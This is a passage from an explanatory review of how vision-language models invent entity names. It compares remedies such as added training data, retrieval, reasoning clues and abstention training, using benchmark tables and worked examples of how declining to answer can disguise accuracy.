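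Someone without access to a model's activations can try a cruder version by covering the place where an object is supposed to be and asking about it again. If the model still reports the object, the object may still be real. In the experiment with black rectangles, LLaVA-1.5 still reported about half of the covered objects, all of which were real.

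## Whether more data, look-up or abstention reduces invented names

To reduce invented names, developers can add more images labelled with names to the training data, let the model look things up, train it to reason better about what it sees, or teach it to decline to answer. Each remedy also tests whether gaps in that data cause the errors, because that explanation predicts a different result for each.

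| Remedy | What to expect if coverage gaps are the cause | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| More data | The model can name the added entities in new photographs | No gain on added entities, or an equal gain on entities left out |
| Look-up | The largest gains are on rare and recent entities | Wrong names are just as common when the search finds the right entity |
| Better reasoning | Little gain on entities the model never learned | Large gains without any new names |
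| Declining | Fewer wrong names, but no more right ones | Wrong names stay as common after the model learns to decline on unknown entities |

### Fewer errors or fewer answers

A lower wrong-answer rate does not by itself show that a remedy worked. In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a model on 1,000 pictures of landmarks before and after a change.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Correct given attempted |
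|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 | 500 | 100 | 44% |
| After | 200 | 250 | 550 | 44% |

The wrong-answer rate has fallen from 50% to 25%, but the model now names half as many landmarks and is no more accurate when it answers. Withholding half of the old model's answers at random would have had the same effect.

For a fairer comparison, the developer could let the old model decline as often as the new one by keeping only its 450 most confident answers. If 260 of those are right, the old model gives 190 wrong names, compared with 250 from the new model, so the change has made things worse. The developer could also adjust both versions until they get the same number right, then compare how many wrong names each gives.

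Ahmed and colleagues compared two training runs of one method for teaching models to decline when the picture doesn't match the question. The runs ended with mirage rates of 6.0% and 14.1%, but the first also wrongly declined 29.2% of valid questions, against 5.6% for the second. With both adjusted to wrongly decline at most 10% of valid questions, the mirage rates were much closer, at 10.3% and 11.9%.

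To test whether new data taught the model a name, the developer needs new photographs of the added entities and a comparison group of entities that were not added. For a method meant to improve reasoning or caution, all the test entities should be absent from the new training data. Otherwise, the model may simply have learned their names.

### Adding rare entities to the training data

According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, Alibaba's team replaced short or generic web captions in its entity data with longer ones written by a language model. The new captions name the main entity and describe its appearance, surroundings and interactions with other things. They could help a model connect a name with visible features, but they could also teach it to guess, as with the caption that named the Sahara hotel.

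The Qwen3-VL team credits its entity data with much better recognition. But the team changed the captions, the sampling and much else at once, so the effect of each change can't be isolated from the model's scores. The sampling also favoured prominent entities, which makes it a poor test of whether more data helps with rare ones.

An experiment with photographs of living things comes closer to isolating the effect. The developers of another vision-language model trained a small version of it three times, using 12 billion tokens each time and changing only which pictures they selected from a set of 162 million covering 366,600 species.

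| Training pictures | Correct on common species | Correct on rare species |
|---|---|---|
| 46 million, chosen at random | 78.9% | 10.5% |
| 46 million, at most 1,000 per species | 79.2% | 44.9% |
| 15 million, at most 100 per species, used three times | 60.3% | 89.4% |

The cleanest comparison is between the first two rows, which used the same number of pictures and the same amount of training. Limiting the common species more than quadrupled accuracy on rare ones without reducing accuracy on common ones. This is strong evidence that coverage gaps cause models to miss names. The stricter limit in the third row helped rare species even more but lowered accuracy on common ones by 19 points. The trade-off might be smaller for a larger model.

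However, frequency can't explain all the results in the table. In the third run, no species had more than 100 pictures, yet the model did far better on the rare ones. The two test sets must differ in some other way, perhaps because the rare species' test pictures look more like their training pictures. The scores also don't show whether the remaining errors were wrong names or refusals.

Huang and colleagues trained models on data about recent events and entities that they had collected for *Worldwide LiveVQA*. The models recalled the new material better after training, but the gains were fragile when the researchers reworded the question or rotated or flipped the picture. The models therefore seem to have partly memorised particular pictures and questions instead of learning to recognise the things in them.

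Rotation can also make familiar things harder to recognise, so a fair test compares the drop in accuracy on new entities with the drop on entities the model already knew. If accuracy falls much further on the new ones, adding their pictures has only partly closed the gap.

### Looking the entity up

A model can also search a collection of pictures or web pages and use the results in its answer, which is called retrieval. This should help most with things too recent to be in the training data. *Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (2025), the predecessor of *Worldwide LiveVQA*, has 107,143 questions about pictures from April 2024 to early May 2025. It tested 17 models and found that search tools improved results on material from after the models' training by an average of 327%, which would raise a score of 10% to about 43%. Averages of relative gains can be misleading, though,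 because a model that starts near zero can improve by several hundred percent and still get most questions wrong.

*CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines more closely where look-up fails. The benchmark has about 6,500 single questions, mostly about pictures taken with smart glasses. Models can search a collection of 68,000 pictures showing 26,000 entities. To make the search realistic, the researchers removed the test pictures from the collection and added up to 30 lookalikes for each one.

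The collection contained 93% of the entities in the questions, but a search with the whole picture found only 52%. Of the 48% that were not found, about 7 percentage points were missing from the collection, and about 41 were in it but the search missed them. Cropping the picture by hand raised the success rate to 58%. Mohammad and Bayazıt report that searching with each region of the picture separately gave a larger gain, from 43% to 71%, for entities that fill less than a tenth of the picture. But their paper contains conflicting figures elsewhere, so this result needs confirmation.

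The next table shows how look-up changed three models' answers. Each cell gives the result without look-up, then with image search, then with both image and web search. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct given attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.2% → 13.5% → 30.1% | 39.1% → 71.0% → 50.1% | 32.8% → 15.6% → 19.8% | 46% → 46% → 60% |
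| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.6% → 37.9% → 49.9% | 38.0% → 36.8% → 22.6% | 25.4% → 25.3% → 27.5% | 59% → 60% → 64% |
| GPT-5 mini | 37.4% → 39.3% → 48.7% | 43.7% → 43.9% → 34.1% | 19.0% → 16.8% → 17.2% | 66% → 70% → 74% |

Image search halved Llama's wrong answers but also halved its right ones, much as in the invented example. GPT-5 mini declined to answer about as often with image search as without it, so its small drop in wrong answers is a real improvement. Adding web search gave all three models more right answers than they had without look-up. Gemini also gave slightly more wrong answers, because it declined less often.

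Most of the questions ask for a fact, such as the price of a sofa, so these figures don't measure how often models invent names. Web search can supply a missing fact, but it helps little if the model searches under the wrong name. A lookalike in the results may even make things worse, because an entry about the Forbidden City, returned for a picture of Mukden Palace, looks like evidence for the wrong name.

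Commercial systems with search still did worse on less popular entities. Wang and colleagues attribute this both to the difficulty of recognising such entities and to the lack of information about them. To find out whether look-up helps rare entities more than common ones, researchers would have to compare the gap between the two groups with and without search. They could also look only at questions for which the search found the right entity. Wrong names there would be hard to blame on missing training data, since the search had supplied the correct name.

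### Reasoning about distinctive details

Better reasoning can only help a model retrieve names it has already learned. Min and colleagues added distinctive clues to reasoning that had failed. The clues helped most when added before the model had suggested any name, but adding them afterwards still raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. Adding a general description afterwards lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

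The clues were unusually good because GPT-6.1 Sol proposed them after seeing the right answer, and the researchers kept only those from which another model could name the entity without the picture. A model working alone has to find such a clue and recognise that it matters.

The researchers then tried to teach this skill with a method called ClueRL. The model answers each training question eight times. A judge model rewards correct answers and gives an extra reward to the part of the reasoning that states a useful clue. The table compares the original model with a version trained with only the correct-answer reward and a version trained with both rewards.

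| Test | Qwen3.5-4B: original → answers → answers and clues | Qwen3.5-9B: original → answers → answers and clues |
|---|---|---|
| WorldVQA | 17.5% → 18.3% → 19.0% | 20.5% → 21.1% → 22.3% |
| SimpleVQA | 43.6% → 43.9% → 45.1% | 44.6% → 45.0% → 45.4% |
| ViQuAE | 36.6% → 39.3% → 39.5% | 41.6% → 44.4% → 45.4% |

The researchers had removed every test entity from the training pictures, so the gains probably come from better retrieval of names the models already knew. Part of the gain was in consistency. Of 2,264 pictures from SimpleVQA and ViQuAE, the 9B model recognised the entity in all eight attempts for 794, up from 693.

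The gains on WorldVQA, which has many obscure entities, were under two points. This fits the idea that most of the remaining errors come from coverage gaps, but it's weak evidence because the training changed the models' reasoning only slightly. When a picture contained a useful clue, the 4B model mentioned one 63.2% of the time, up from 59.0%. The researchers could find such a clue for only 30.4% of the WorldVQA questions, which limits how much this method can help.

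### Teaching a model to decline

Teaching a model to abstain does not teach it any new names, so it tests whether a model that lacks a name has to invent one. Most attempts use preference training, which shows the model pairs of responses and makes it more likely to give the better one.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, use "entity" to mean any object mentioned in the text, so their preference training deals with objects rather than names. They use an image editor to remove or replace objects, make similar changes to the instructions, and train the model to prefer the originals. They also train it to prefer the better of two responses.

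This reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's per-caption hallucination rate from 52.3% to 7.2%, while ordinary preference training on the same data reduced it to 19.1%. With a different training set, the rate fell only to 38.1%. The model's score on a general perception test dropped by 7.1%, and the main results include neither recall nor description length. Even if the improvement is real, it is in identifying objects such as benches rather than in naming palaces.

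Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, trained models to decline questions beyond their knowledge. They first had the model answer questions about clear pictures, ten times each, and counted a question as known if at least seven answers were right. They then trained the model to favour the right answer over a refusal for known questions, and a refusal over its most confident wrong answer for the rest.

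The table shows results for two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 on 3,000 test questions, 40% of them unknown. DPO, CPO and ORPO are preference training methods. Both columns are percentages of all the questions, so a perfect model would correctly decline 40%.

| Method | Correct, 7B / 13B | Rightly declined, 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% / 49.9% | 1.8% / 4.3% |
| No training, examples in the prompt | 45.5% / 49.6% | 12.4% / 19.8% |
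| Fine-tuning | 34.4% / 34.4% | 32.7% / 39.1% |
| DPO | 51.9% / 50.2% | 5.5% / 6.7% |
| CPO | 44.4% / 44.9% | 13.9% / 19.0% |
| ORPO | 45.9% / 45.8% | 14.1% / 20.4% |

After fine-tuning, the 7B model declined to answer about 82% of the unknown questions, but it also lost a quarter of its correct answers. The 13B model lost almost a third. With ORPO, the 7B model lost no correct answers but declined only 35% of the unknown questions.

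Putting a few examples in the prompt worked almost as well as ORPO on the 7B model. On the 13B model it worked better than ORPO, with nearly the same rate of correct refusals and a correct-answer rate 3.8 points higher. Combining ORPO with examples raised the 13B model's correct refusals to 33.9%, but its correct answers fell to 42.7%. A developer should compare any training method with a good prompt before training the model.

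Song and colleagues' main score adds the two columns, so a correct refusal counts as much as a correct answer. On the remaining questions, the model either answered wrongly or refused when it could have answered, so the table doesn't give a wrong-answer rate.

The results still show that a model doesn't have to guess when it lacks knowledge. They are weaker evidence about names, because the questions are about facts related to what the picture shows. LLaVA-1.5 is also an old model, and newer ones may be easier or harder to train this way.

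A refusal can still contain hallucinations. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested language models on concepts that don't exist. Of the 64 refusals the researchers read, 23 went on to make specific factual claims about related concepts, and in 11 of the 64, some of that information was false or invented. A vision-language model could similarly decline to name a palace and then give false details about a similar one, so an evaluator should check the rest of a refusal before counting it as safe.
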